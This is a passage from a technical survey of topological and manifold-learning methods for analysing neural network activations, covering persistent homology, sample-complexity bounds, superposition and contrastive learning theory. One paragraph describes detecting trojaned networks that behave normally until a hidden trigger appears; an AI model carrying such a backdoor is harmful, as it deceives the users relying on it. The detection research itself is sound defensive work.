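Some researchers treat a network's units as points. The distance between two units is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between their activations over many inputs, so units whose activations rise and fall together are close. Ballester and colleagues describe how Corneanu and colleagues (2020) used this distance to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. They computed a persistence diagram of the units and fitted a linear formula for the gap, using the average lifetime of the diagram's features and the average midpoint between their birth and death. The formula seemed to work in controlled tests on images. A follow-up study of larger networks used samples of units and inputs because the full computation was not feasible.

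A natural comparison would be with the plain average of each unit's highest correlation, which might predict the gap just as well. When two groups of units merge, the death value is the distance between the closest pair of units across the two groups, so the average death value for pieces is an average over selected correlations. The later work also targeted correlations, developing training methods that directly reduce those between pairs of units.

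The same approach has had more success at finding trojaned networks, which behave normally until an input contains a hidden trigger. Zheng and colleagues (2021) trained 70 clean networks and 70 trojaned ones on handwritten digits. The average death value for pieces was significantly lower in the trojaned networks. Some of the loops in the trojaned networks' diagrams contained links between early and late layers, which the clean networks lacked. These links also hinted at how the trigger works, which a single average correlation would not do. Classifiers trained on summaries of the diagrams outperformed other leading detectors at the time.

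*AdaBet* (Tenison, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses topology to decide which layers of a trained network to retrain on new data. It counts the loops in each layer's activations, divides by the layer's size and favours layers with high scores. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was on average 2.5% higher than with methods that use gradients, and peak memory use was 40% lower. The memory reduction comes from avoiding gradients, so other statistics calculated from activations could provide it too. Tenison and colleagues also mapped the activations of VGG-16 with UMAP and counted the clusters. The cluster counts ranked the layers similarly, but the loop counts distinguished more finely between them.

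The meaning of the loop counts is also somewhat uncertain. Tenison and colleagues report that the number of pieces always equalled the number of inputs, which suggests that they count every feature at any scale, including the short-lived ones that analysts normally treat as noise. If so, the loop count may still be useful for choosing layers, but it wouldn't be a Betti number of the activation manifold.

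### Language models

Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, studied how long loops last as text passes through a model. They used zigzag persistence, in which the layer number replaces the radius. At each layer they joined every prompt's final activation to its four nearest neighbours and filled in the triangles and tetrahedra to form a complex. Between consecutive layers they inserted the part that the two layers' complexes share. A loop survives from one layer to the next if it also exists in this shared part. Its lifetime is measured in layers, and a short lifetime means the model is quickly rearranging the prompts relative to each other.

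They applied this to four 32-layer models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Pythia, using film reviews, general text, mathematical problems and computer code. Most of the features were loops, with tens of thousands in a layer. The pattern was similar in all four models. Many loops appeared in the early layers and soon vanished. Loops that appeared in the middle layers tended to last longest. The layers after that made smaller adjustments, and many of the older loops survived. The last two or three layers rearranged the prompts again.

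To test whether these phases matter, Gardinazzi and colleagues removed five consecutive layers at a time and measured accuracy on a common-sense reasoning test. Removing early layers reduced accuracy almost to chance, while removing layers after the middle had little effect. Removing the last layers lowered accuracy again. This supports their description of the phases, but a simpler measure, such as the share of each prompt's nearest neighbours that stays the same from one layer to the next, might also reveal them.

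They then used the lifetimes to choose which layers to remove, and compared the results with two existing methods. Those methods measure how similar the activations are before and after a layer or block of layers, and remove the parts that change them least. For a given number of layers to remove, both existing methods chose the same ones. Across 11 combinations of model and test, the topological method was more accurate in five, less accurate in three and equally accurate in the three that used Llama 3. Its largest advantage was with Mistral on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where its accuracy was 53.2%, against 38.2% for the existing methods. With Llama 2 on the same test, it did worse, at 37.4% against 44.0%.

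## Why is it hard to recover a manifold from activations by algorithm?

Persistent homology can count the loops in a set of activations, but it doesn't give an activation's position on any of them. Manifold learning is meant to find that position, and it works well on a Swiss roll, where a thousand points lie on one clean, two-dimensional sheet. The activations of a language model have more dimensions and mix many concepts together, and nobody knows the right answer in advance.

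### The number of samples

Covering a *d*-dimensional cube of side 1 with a grid of points 0.1 apart takes about 10ᵈ points, which is 100 for a square and 10²⁰ for a 20-dimensional cube. The estimated dimension of a language model's layers is often in the tens. Cheng and colleagues took 50,000 activations from each text collection. A 20-dimensional grid with that many points would have fewer than two along each side.

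An algorithm also needs enough points from a curved manifold to tell apart any sections that pass close to each other. The usual measure of this difficulty is the reach, τ, the largest distance such that every point closer than τ to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. The reach of a Swiss roll is at most half the gap between adjacent turns.

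Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, gave a guarantee for recovering Betti numbers. Draw *n* points evenly at random from the manifold and place a ball of radius ε, less than half the reach, around each one. The union of the balls has the same Betti numbers as the manifold with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > β₁(ln β₂ + ln(1/δ))

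Here β₁ is roughly the manifold's volume divided by the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius ε/4, and β₂ is the same with radius ε/8. Both include a small correction for curvature. With a radius of 1, ε close to 0.5, and 95% confidence, about 175 points are enough for a circle, 2,550 for an ordinary sphere, and 290 billion for a ten-dimensional sphere.

No algorithm can avoid this growth in general. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (Balakrishnan, Rinaldo and colleagues, 2011) proved that the number of samples needed in the worst case grows like τ⁻ᵈ, apart from logarithmic factors, where τ is the reach and *d* is the manifold's dimension. The proof compares two nearly identical manifolds. In the plane, one is a long, thin loop. The other is the same loop with a short section cut out of the middle and the ends closed up, which makes two loops. No method can distinguish them unless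 a sample lands in the part where they differ. In *d* dimensions, that part's volume is proportional to τᵈ, so halving the reach of a 20-dimensional manifold multiplies the required number of samples by about a million.

Computation time can be an even bigger problem. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, described an algorithm that decides whether data lie near any *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most *V* and reach at least τ. (It may give either answer in borderline cases.) The number of samples depends on *d*, *V*, τ and the permitted mean squared distance ε, but not on the dimension of the surrounding space. However, the number of arithmetic operations is

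exp(C (V/τᵈ) n ln(1/τ))

where *n* is the number of samples and *C* depends only on *d*. Take a surface with *V* = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01. If we set the unknown constants to 1, the formulas give about 200 billion samples and a number of operations with about 20 trillion digits. This is an upper limit for one algorithm, so it doesn't prove that the task requires so much work.

Other results describe how quickly an estimated manifold approaches the true one as the number of samples grows. They measure error by the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from a point on either shape to the nearest point on the other. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) compares two of these rates for n samples from a d-dimensional manifold. Genovese and colleagues proved in 2012 that, for data with some noise, the best worst-case error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/(2+d)). A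 2018 algorithm by Fefferman and others guarantees an error of about n^(−1/d) when there is almost no noise. In 20 dimensions, halving the error would take about 2,000 times as many samples at the first rate and about a million times as many at the second.

Koulakis and Seibold tested these rates on images of squares, ellipses and hearts that varied in up to four ways, such as size and rotation. When they fitted flat patches to the data, the error fell at close to the slower rate, n^(−1/d), as theory predicts. An autoencoder's error fell at about the same rate or more slowly.

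Most of these bounds are for the worst case, and some manifolds need far fewer points. If we know that a 20-dimensional shape is flat, 21 points are enough to determine it. An algorithm can therefore do much better if it correctly assumes how one part of a manifold relates to another.

### Regions without samples

Bengio and Monperrus (2005), in *Non-Local Manifold Tangent Learning*, showed that manifold-learning algorithms such as locally linear embedding and Laplacian eigenmaps estimate the tangent space at a point *x* almost entirely from the differences x − xₖ between *x* and its near neighbours. Isomap uses distances across the whole dataset, but they proved that its tangent spaces also lie in the span of these differences. These methods therefore have little information about the tangent space at a point with no near neighbours.

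They give the example of sliding a high-contrast image sideways. A small shift changes only the pixels at the edges of objects. After a shift of one pixel, the edges may barely overlap with the old ones, so the tangent direction can change almost completely. A local method needs new samples for every such step, and more of them at higher resolution, even though the rule for shifting an image stays the same.

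Bengio and Monperrus instead trained a small neural network to predict the tangent space at *x* from *x* itself. Because the same weights apply everywhere, samples from one region can improve the prediction in another. They tested it on 40 short pieces of sine curves at different heights, with four points on each. They measured error as the squared sine of the angle between the predicted tangent and the direction to a nearby point. On new data, the error was 0.81 for PCA on each point's neighbours, 0.25 for the network and 0.09 for the true tangent.

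They also trained the network on pairs of handwritten digits, each pair being an original and a slightly rotated copy. The network could then rotate an image of the letter M, which it had never seen, while PCA on neighbours did much worse. This worked because rotation follows the same rule for every image. We don't know in advance whether the concepts in a language model share such a rule.

### Noise and false links

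Even with plenty of samples, a method based on neighbours requires a limit on how far away a neighbour can be. If the limit is too small, noise dominates the differences between neighbouring points, and if it is too large, the neighbourhood includes points from other parts of the manifold.

Isomap estimates distances along the manifold by adding up the lengths of links between neighbours, so a single false link can distort many of them. Suppose 100 points lie along a spiral, each one unit from the next, and noise creates a false link of length 1 between points 20 and 80. The estimated distance between the two ends falls from 99 to 40. The false link shortens 2,015 of the 4,950 pairwise distances, about 41%.

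Balasubramanian and Schwartz (2002), in *The Isomap Algorithm and Topological Stability*, showed that noise can make Isomap fail on the Swiss roll its inventors had used. Linking points less than 5 units apart had worked on the clean data, but the same threshold produced a map with large folds after they added noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5% of the gap between turns. They argued that choosing the right neighbourhood size requires knowing the shape of the manifold, which is what the algorithm is supposed to find.

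Tenenbaum, de Silva and Langford, who invented Isomap, replied that it worked on the same noisy data with a neighbourhood size between 4.3 and 4.6. They also showed how to choose a size without knowing the shape, by trying a range of sizes and looking for one that keeps nearly all the points connected while letting a flat map reproduce the estimated distances well. This worked for noise of up to about 12% of the gap with 1,000 points, and up to 20% with 2,000 points.

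This works well for a Swiss roll, which unrolls onto a flat plane. It works less well for a closed surface such as a sphere, because a flat map of it distorts distances even if every link is correct. The inventors acknowledged that with too much noise, no neighbourhood size will avoid false links.

Enough noise makes recovery impossible for any algorithm. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that if samples come evenly from a tube around the manifold and the tube's radius is at least twice the reach, two manifolds with different Betti numbers can produce exactly the same data. For Gaussian noise, which affects every coordinate independently, their recovery guarantee applies only when the standard deviation is less than τ/(8√D), where τ is the reach and *D* is the dimension of the surrounding space. For a layer with 4,096 units, this limit is 1/512 of the reach.

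### Hard functions on a known curve

Researchers want to recover a manifold partly to understand what the network computes from a point's position on it. But a function can be hard to learn even when the manifold is known. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

Their proof uses a smooth curve inside an *n*-dimensional cube. The curve has intrinsic dimension 1 and never bends sharply, but it winds past many of the cube's corners. If its reach stays constant as *n* grows, the number of corners it passes grows like 2ⁿ, which is about 10³⁰ when *n* is 100. Each corner's coordinates form a string of zeros and ones, so random points on the curve look much like random binary strings. A small ReLU network can compute whether a chosen set of digits in the string contains an odd or even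 number of ones. Earlier work had shown that such functions are very hard to learn from random strings, and Kiani and colleagues extended the proof to random points on the curve.

The result applies to algorithms that learn from averages over the data, measured with limited precision, which is a standard model of training by gradient descent. The number of averages such an algorithm must query grows exponentially with a power of *n*, even if its designer knows the curve. In the paper's experiments, networks learned these functions only when the cube had few dimensions, even though every training step used new samples.

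The difficulty comes from the curve's length. If a manageable number of samples covers the manifold, the function is easy to learn, because a network with moderate weights gives similar outputs for nearby inputs, so a learner can copy the answer from the nearest sample. When Kiani and colleagues drew inputs from a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 training examples were enough for a low error, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. They suspect real data fall between these two cases.

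Researchers can read a trained network's weights, so they don't have to learn its function from examples and the theorem doesn't limit them directly. But the theorem does show that a function of a single coordinate can be extremely complicated, so finding the coordinate may not be enough to explain the computation.

### Many manifolds added together

The difficulties so far would arise with a single manifold. In a language model, a text can involve several concepts at once, each with its own manifold. Bhalla and colleagues describe this as an additive mixture of manifolds:

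x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the few active concepts *i*

Here mᵢ is the value of concept *i*, such as "Tuesday", and fᵢ maps each possible value to a point in activation space. The curve or surface for concept *i* spans kᵢ dimensions, and superposition occurs when the kᵢ of all concepts sum to more than the layer's width. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a simplified model and do not claim that real networks follow it exactly.

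An example without superposition already causes trouble. Suppose a layer has 100 dimensions and stores 50 concepts, each on a circle of radius 1 in its own plane, with all the planes perpendicular. Every concept is active, and its angle is random and independent of the others. The squared distance between two activations is

Σ (2 − 2 cos Δᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the difference between their angles on circle *i*. Each term has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so the total has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If the first circle represents the weekday and two activations share the same weekday, the first term is zero and the mean falls only to 98. This is a fifth of a standard deviation, so activations with the same weekday are hardly closer together than any others.

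A larger sample doesn't help much. Among 50,000 random activations, the nearest neighbour of a given point is typically at a squared distance of about 60, so cos Δᵢ averages 0.4. On any one circle, the neighbour's angle differs from the point's by about 60 degrees on average, compared with 90 degrees for a random activation. Since weekdays are about 51 degrees apart, even the nearest neighbour usually represents a different day.

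PCA can't find the circles either. Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and is uncorrelated with the others, so every direction has the same variance. The data contain enough information to identify the circles, because the points form a circle when projected onto a single concept's plane but not when projected onto a plane that mixes two concepts. But an algorithm has to search for those planes, and neither PCA nor nearest neighbours narrows the search.

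The example also shows why it matters to separate the concepts first. Together the 50 circles form a 50-dimensional torus, which would take far too many samples to cover. Each circle on its own would need only about 175 points by the formula of Niyogi and colleagues.

Researchers can isolate a circle if they already know which concept it represents. In this example, they could vary the weekday and keep the other 49 angles fixed. The squared distance would then be 2 − 2 cos Δ, and the seven activations would form a regular heptagon. Bhalla and colleagues do something similar in real models with sentence templates that vary mainly one concept, such as age, temperature or colour. A person has to choose the concept, so the method doesn't automatically discover unknown manifolds.

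If only a few concepts are active in each text, each activation contains fewer competing signals, but the samples are spread over more manifolds. With three of 1,000 concepts active at a time, there are about 166 million combinations, each with its own three-dimensional torus. Even with 50,000 activations, almost all of these tori would contain no samples.

### Distance, scale and ground truth

These calculations assume that straight-line distance is the right measure of similarity, but a network can store an important concept on a small circle. A circle with a radius of 0.1 adds at most 0.04 to any squared distance, so an algorithm that treats small variations as noise would discard it, even though later layers can multiply that signal by a large weight. Mackey and colleagues experimented with alternatives to straight-line distance but say that more work is needed.

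Different methods can also give conflicting estimates of basic properties of the same data, such as its dimension. Ansuini and colleagues used neighbour distances to estimate that images of handwritten digits have about 13 dimensions. Kiani and colleagues used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Near the data manifold, the model's corrections point straight back towards it, so the number of independent directions among them should equal the number of dimensions perpendicular to the manifold. Subtracting this number from the number of pixels gives the intrinsic dimension. Their estimates for individual digits ranged from 66 to 120, although one digit should not have more dimensions than the full set. For types of clothing in Fashion-MNIST, their estimates ranged from 125 to 596, in images with only 784 pixels.

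Such estimates can't be checked on real data, because the right answer isn't known. Koulakis and Seibold point out that many guarantees depend on a manifold's reach, volume or curvature, which researchers can rarely observe. They therefore built test sets by rotating, moving and resizing simple images in small, regular steps. Because the steps are known, they could use the differences between adjacent images to find the manifold's local directions, and from these calculate its curvature, volume and reach with little error. On spheres and other simple surfaces of known curvature, a general-purpose estimator was substantially less accurate than their method, even when they gave it the best neighbourhood size for every point.

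This approach works only for manifolds of up to four or five dimensions. With 20 steps in each direction, a five-dimensional grid has 3.2 million images, and a 20-dimensional grid would have about 10²⁶. A method that passes the test in four dimensions may still fail on the activations of a language model. The same study found that in an autoencoder trained on these images, curvature tended to increase and reach tended to decrease in deeper layers. According to the worst-case results above, a smaller reach makes a manifold harder to recover.

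### Using the network to find tangent spaces

Researchers can calculate how each layer of a network transforms its input, which gives them information that a cloud of points does not. Mackey and colleagues used this to estimate tangent spaces. They find the directions from one input embedding to its neighbours, then calculate where the network sends a small step in each direction. The result is called a pushforward. This method needs no nearby activations in the layer under study.

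They used the tangent space to split an activation into linear and curved parts. Suppose

h = a·c + p(θ)

where *c* is the fixed direction of one concept and p(θ) is a point on a circle around the origin, in a plane perpendicular to *c*. A small change in *a* moves *h* along *c*. A small change in θ moves it along the circle, at right angles to p(θ). The tangent space therefore contains *c* but is perpendicular to p(θ), so projecting *h* onto the tangent space gives a·c, and the remainder is p(θ). Nobody has to know *c* or the circle in advance.

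Mackey and colleagues tested this on their 16-dimensional network, which adds two numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53) and reproduces a list of eight numbers. They established a known answer by switching off each part of the input in turn, finding that the addition task used two circles in a four-dimensional space and the list used eight more directions.

The pushforward estimates matched that answer almost perfectly, unlike the noisier estimates from neighbouring activations. When the researchers then replaced each activation with its tangent part alone, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy at addition fell to chance. When they kept only the remainder, it could still add but reproduced the list poorly. The split therefore separated parts of the activation that the network used for different tasks.

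This was a favourable case because the two tasks needed only 12 of the 16 dimensions, so there was no superposition, and the circles were almost perfect and centred on the origin. If a circle of radius 1 were instead centred 3 units from the origin in the same plane, then at some points 90% of the squared length of the vector from the origin would lie along the tangent. The method would then classify a curved feature as mostly linear. Mackey and colleagues argue that the origin is a natural choice in language models because of how these models rescale their activations, but this doesn't guarantee that every curve is centred there.

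Mackey and colleagues also applied both methods to three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the overlap between the resulting tangent spaces on a scale where random spaces score 0 and a space contained in the other scores 1. In OLMo-2 7B, the overlap was only about 0.05. The tangent space estimated from neighbours contained about 98% of an activation's squared length, leaving almost nothing for the curved part. They suspect that the pushforward estimate is poor for this model, but there is no known answer to check it against. The neighbour estimates are also doubtful, since the neighbours came from just 1,000 text sequences.

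The pushforward has its own problems in language models, because it starts from neighbouring token embeddings, which Robinson and colleagues found do not form a smooth manifold. It also describes the effect of slight changes in the input, but real text changes by whole tokens. A circle of weekdays that first appears in the middle layers may therefore be easier to detect directly from the activations.

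To see which part of an activation carries recognisable concepts, the researchers used a linear readout to score words from activations. They checked how highly it ranked words that the model should represent, such as the intermediate answer to a two-step question. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the median rank, averaged over six kinds of test, was 462 for the full activation, 137 for its tangent part and 9,609 for the remainder. In OLMo-2, however, the remainder gave better results than the full activation on arithmetic, where other researchers have found curved features. Because the readout is linear, it may detect concepts more easily when the model stores them as directions.

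## Does the success of contrastive learning count as manifold learning?

Manifold-learning algorithms usually identify neighbouring points by measuring distances, which are a poor guide in activations that mix many concepts. Contrastive learning instead makes two altered copies of an unlabelled input and treats them as neighbours. It trains a network to give the copies similar representations while pushing the representations of different inputs apart. The method has been very successful with images, and its loss function comes from work on manifold learning. However, its success may be partly due to the alterations people choose and the design of the networks, so it is not clear evidence for the manifold view.

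### The loss

Take a photograph of a dog and make two altered copies, or views, by cropping it in two places and changing the colours. A network *f* turns each view into a list of numbers, scaled to length 1. The similarity *s* of two views is the dot product of their lists, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. For a view *x*, its partner *x*⁺ and views *x*ᵢ of other images, the most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is

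−log [ exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(x, xᵢ)/τ)) ]

The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose τ = 0.5 and the dog's first view has a similarity of 0.2 with its partner, 0.1 with a view of a cat and −0.3 with a view of a truck. The three exponentials are 1.49, 1.22 and 0.55, so the fraction is 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. If training raises the similarity between the partners to 0.9, the first exponential becomes 6.05 and the loss falls to 0.26. A network could also make partners identical by sending every image to the same point. All three similarities would then be 1, the fraction would be one third and the loss would rise to 1.10, so including the other images prevents the representation from collapsing.

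### From nearest neighbours to contrastive learning

Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis* (2004), trained a distance for use in nearest-neighbour classification. Their method, NCA, multiplies each input by a matrix *A*. Each point then picks a neighbour at random and takes its label, with closer neighbours more likely:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axⱼ‖²) / Σₖ exp(−‖Axᵢ − Axₖ‖²)

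Training adjusts *A* to maximise the expected number of correct labels. If *A* has only two rows, the result is also a two-dimensional map of the data. In lecture slides, Salakhutdinov replaces the matrix with a deep network, which is close to what Olah later tried with the k-NN layer.

The formula for p(j|i) also appears in stochastic neighbour embedding (SNE), the predecessor of t-SNE. According to the University of Toronto's *Dimensionality Reduction @ Toronto* page, SNE and NCA measure similarity in almost the same way, but NCA uses class labels.

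InfoNCE has this form too. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2s, so exp(s/τ) equals exp(−distance²/(2τ)) times a constant that cancels from the fraction. SNE compares this fraction with target probabilities calculated from distances in the original data. If we set the target to 1 for the partner view and 0 for everything else, SNE's loss becomes the contrastive loss. The remaining difference is that SNE moves points freely, while contrastive learning trains a network to place them.

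The link with manifold learning was explicit from the start. Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, wanted to fix two weaknesses of existing manifold-learning methods. Most needed a meaningful distance between inputs, and most could not place a new input on the map. Hadsell and colleagues trained a network on pairs instead. If *D* is the distance between two outputs, a similar pair costs ½D² and a dissimilar pair costs

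½ max(0, m − D)²

With a margin of m = 1, a dissimilar pair at distance 0.4 adds 0.18 to the loss, and a dissimilar pair more than 1 apart adds nothing. The following year, LeCun (2007) listed this method alongside NCA as "Invariant Manifold Learning" in a set of slides.

"Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping" tests a contrastive network on 972 photographs of an aeroplane, taken from 18 directions and 9 elevations under 6 kinds of lighting. Photographs counted as similar if they came from adjacent camera positions, whatever the lighting. The network had three outputs, and the held-out photographs formed a cylinder in that space. Camera direction varied around the cylinder and elevation varied along it, while lighting had no effect. Locally linear embedding, given the same neighbours, arranged the photographs by lighting. The camera positions, once linked to their neighbours,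 already form a cylindrical grid, so the list of similar pairs supplied the topology. The network still had to learn how to infer camera position from pixels.

### The same equations

Anyone who counts the later success of contrastive learning as support for the manifold view has to show that its losses still solve a manifold-learning problem. Balestriero and LeCun (2022), in *Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Recover Global and Local Spectral Embedding Methods*, proved this for several of them. VICReg, a related method that does not push individual pairs apart, minimises

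Σ Gᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where *z* is a representation and Gᵢⱼ is 1 for two views of the same image and 0 otherwise. Two further terms keep each coordinate spread out and the coordinates uncorrelated. If both conditions hold exactly, the solution found by Laplacian eigenmaps also minimises VICReg's loss.

The connection drawn between Isomap and SimCLR, a widely used method that trains with InfoNCE, is looser. Both methods look for points whose dot products match a table of similarities. Isomap computes these similarities from shortest paths through a graph, but SimCLR's table records only which samples are partners. The proof also replaces SimCLR's loss with a squared-error version.

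These equivalences don't explain why images of the same kind end up near each other. In a training set, each image is linked only to its own views, so the graph consists of thousands of separate pieces. VICReg's sum is zero whenever the views of each image coincide, wherever the different images lie. Many arrangements therefore tie for the best score, including some that mix dogs with trucks, so something else must bring the dogs together.

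### Connected classes

In *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021) propose that images outside the training set provide the missing links. Their augmentation graph contains every view of every possible natural image. The weight w(x, x′) of the link between two views is the probability that one randomly chosen image produces both. Two French bulldogs may look very different, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs connects them. An image of a dog and an image of a cat almost never produce the same view.

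A classical way to find clusters in a graph is to approximate its table of weights with dot products. If w(x) is the total weight of a view's links, we look for a function *f* that minimises the sum, over all pairs of views, of

[ w(x, x′)/√(w(x)w(x′)) − √(w(x)w(x′)) · f(x)·f(x′) ]²

Expanding the square gives a constant, a term −2w(x, x′) f(x)·f(x′), and a term w(x)w(x′) (f(x)·f(x′))². Since w(x, x′) is the chance of drawing two views as partners and w(x)w(x′) is the chance of drawing them independently, the sum equals a constant plus

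−2 · average over partners of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average over independent views of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

This is a contrastive loss, and a network can minimise it without anyone building the graph. On standard image datasets, it performed about as well as SimCLR.

HaoChen and colleagues then showed that a linear classifier trained on the resulting representation has error at most α/ρ², up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here α is the error rate of the best possible classifier that sees a single view, and ρ measures how well connected the clusters are. A small ρ means that we can split the graph into more parts than it has natural clusters without cutting much edge weight. If α is 0.00001 and ρ is 0.05, α/ρ² is 0.004.

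One of their examples is close to the manifold hypothesis. Each class lies on its own manifold, and the views are made by adding faint noise, so the graph links only points that are near each other. Two points of the same class can be much farther apart than the centres of two classes, so clustering by distance fails. The contrastive loss still separates the classes, because short links connect the points within each manifold and almost none cross between manifolds.

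This is also relevant to the sample limits that make direct manifold learning hard. HaoChen and colleagues point out that the graph of a real training set would have almost no edges, and a proof based on it would need exponentially many samples. Their proof needs only polynomially many because it assumes that a network of limited complexity can represent the solution.

### Recovering what varies

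Manifold learning aims to find coordinates for whatever varies in the data, which is more than keeping classes together. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) proved that a contrastive loss can recover these coordinates too, under three assumptions. The first is that an unknown one-to-one function produces each input from hidden factors *z*, such as position and lighting. The second is that *z* is uniformly distributed over a sphere. The third is that the factors *z* and *z*′ of two partners occur together with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z′), where κ is a constant.

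With unlimited negative examples, the loss measures how well a distribution proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) fits the real pairs. The fit is perfect only if f(x)·f(x′) equals z·z′ times a constant. A map of the sphere that preserves dot products in this way can only rotate, reflect and rescale it, so the network recovers all the factors up to a rotation or reflection.

Zimmermann and colleagues used a random network to generate inputs from ten factors. A linear formula predicted the factors from the learned representation with an R² of 99.4%, compared with 67% from the raw inputs. When they violated their assumptions in various ways, R² stayed between 98.1% and 99.9%. It dropped sharply when the factors varied less across the dataset than between partners, because partners were then no more alike than random inputs. Nobody can run the same test on natural photographs, because their true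 factors are unknown.

### People choose the neighbours

An experiment from the 2006 paper shows how much the learned map depends on which images are paired. Hadsell and colleagues took 6,000 images of handwritten fours and nines and added copies shifted 3 or 6 pixels left or right. When they paired each image with its five nearest neighbours in pixel distance, the network produced five separate clusters, one for each position. They then also paired each image with its own shifted copies and those of its neighbours. The five clusters disappeared, and all the versions of a digit landed close together. The loss function was the same in both cases, and the improvement came from the researchers' knowledge that shifting a digit doesn't change what it is.

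Direct manifold learning has to find the neighbours itself, which it could not do reliably. Balestriero and LeCun note that the choice of graph is crucial to Laplacian eigenmaps, which often build it from nearest neighbours in the input, whereas self-supervised methods get it from augmentations. The success of contrastive learning is therefore not evidence that an algorithm can recover a manifold from points alone.

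The choice of views also determines what the network ignores. If views differ in colour, training favours a representation without colour, which would work poorly for telling ripe fruit from unripe. The aeroplane's cylinder leaves out lighting, although the photographs vary in lighting too. The learned shape is therefore a deliberately simplified version of the data manifold.

Defenders can reply that people supply very little information. A few general rules for cropping and recolouring apply to millions of images, and nobody has to label the images. The pairs in the aeroplane experiment were all local, but the network arranged the photographs correctly over the full circle. Pairs can also come from the data, for example from consecutive frames of a video. NNCLR, a variant of SimCLR, builds its pairs from nearest neighbours.

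This is a good answer for images and video. It is less useful for language model activations, because no equally general rule produces pairs that share one concept and differ in everything else. Sentence templates can produce such pairs, but only for concepts that someone has already chosen.

### The network's own contribution

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (Saunshi, Ash and colleagues, 2022) raised a different objection, that a low contrastive loss does not guarantee a useful representation. In its simplest example, each input is a string of +1s and −1s, and its label depends only on the first few entries. Each view of an input keeps those entries and shrinks the rest by a random factor. These views seem ideal because they vary only the entries that don't affect the label.

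| Representation | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 4.939 | 100% |
| Useless, but with the same loss | 4.939 | 50% |
| Two-layer network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Two-layer network, with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear map | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear map has the worst loss in the table but is almost perfectly accurate. The useless representation can exist because shrinking an entry doesn't change its sign, so views of different strings never coincide, and the loss depends only on how well the representation keeps different strings apart. Suppose a representation puts two dogs near each other and two trucks near each other. If we swap the positions of one dog and one truck, the loss stays the same, but a linear classifier may no longer be able to separate dogs from trucks.

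Real views may be nearly as revealing. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to identify which of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of the same class a view came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. If views overlap this little across the whole graph, ρ is tiny and the theorem of HaoChen and colleagues guarantees almost nothing. The test doesn't prove that they do, because the graph in the theorem contains all possible images, and many of those are more alike than any two of the 5,000.

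Saunshi and colleagues also added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image, which let a network match views without using the object. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a ResNet but classified images little better than chance. The ResNet didn't use the extra pixels and still classified well. With SimCLR's usual views, all three architectures behaved similarly. Even with these views, Saunshi and colleagues could deliberately train a slightly modified ResNet to have a low loss and poor accuracy.

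Theorists have largely accepted this point and built it into their models. HaoChen and Ma (2022), in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning*, analysed networks of limited capacity and showed that such networks recover the clusters that suit their architecture and ignore many others. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) goes further and concludes that when the pairs are not diverse enough, the contrastive loss cannot determine the geometry of the hidden factors, however much data there is, and the architecture has to supply the missing constraint.

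A proponent of manifold learning can accept this too, since Bengio and Monperrus also relied on a neural network's shared weights. But then the data, the views and the architecture together explain the success of contrastive learning, so we cannot credit it to the manifold structure of the data alone.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

Recent methods often don't push individual examples apart. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the representation of one view from that of another, and needs some other protection against collapse. Earlier versions relied on several training tricks. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaced them with a single loss term that pushes the representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud equally wide in every direction. The term projects the representations onto random lines and penalizes projections that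 differ from a bell curve. A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet with only a linear classifier added.

LeJEPA uses the Gaussian because it minimises prediction error when the later task is unknown. Part of the proof concerns nearest-neighbour prediction, which is applied here to a finished representation, whereas in NCA it was the training objective. The choice of views still depends on prior knowledge of the data. LeJEPA's training loss tracked accuracy closely for one type of transformer. This is useful in practice but does not answer Saunshi and colleagues, whose examples compare different architectures.

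Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that LeJEPA recovers hidden factors up to a rotation or reflection if the factors are independent and Gaussian. In their model, partners have factors *z* and

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is now the correlation between partners. Any learned coordinate is a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, w₃ of its variance. Its correlation between partners is

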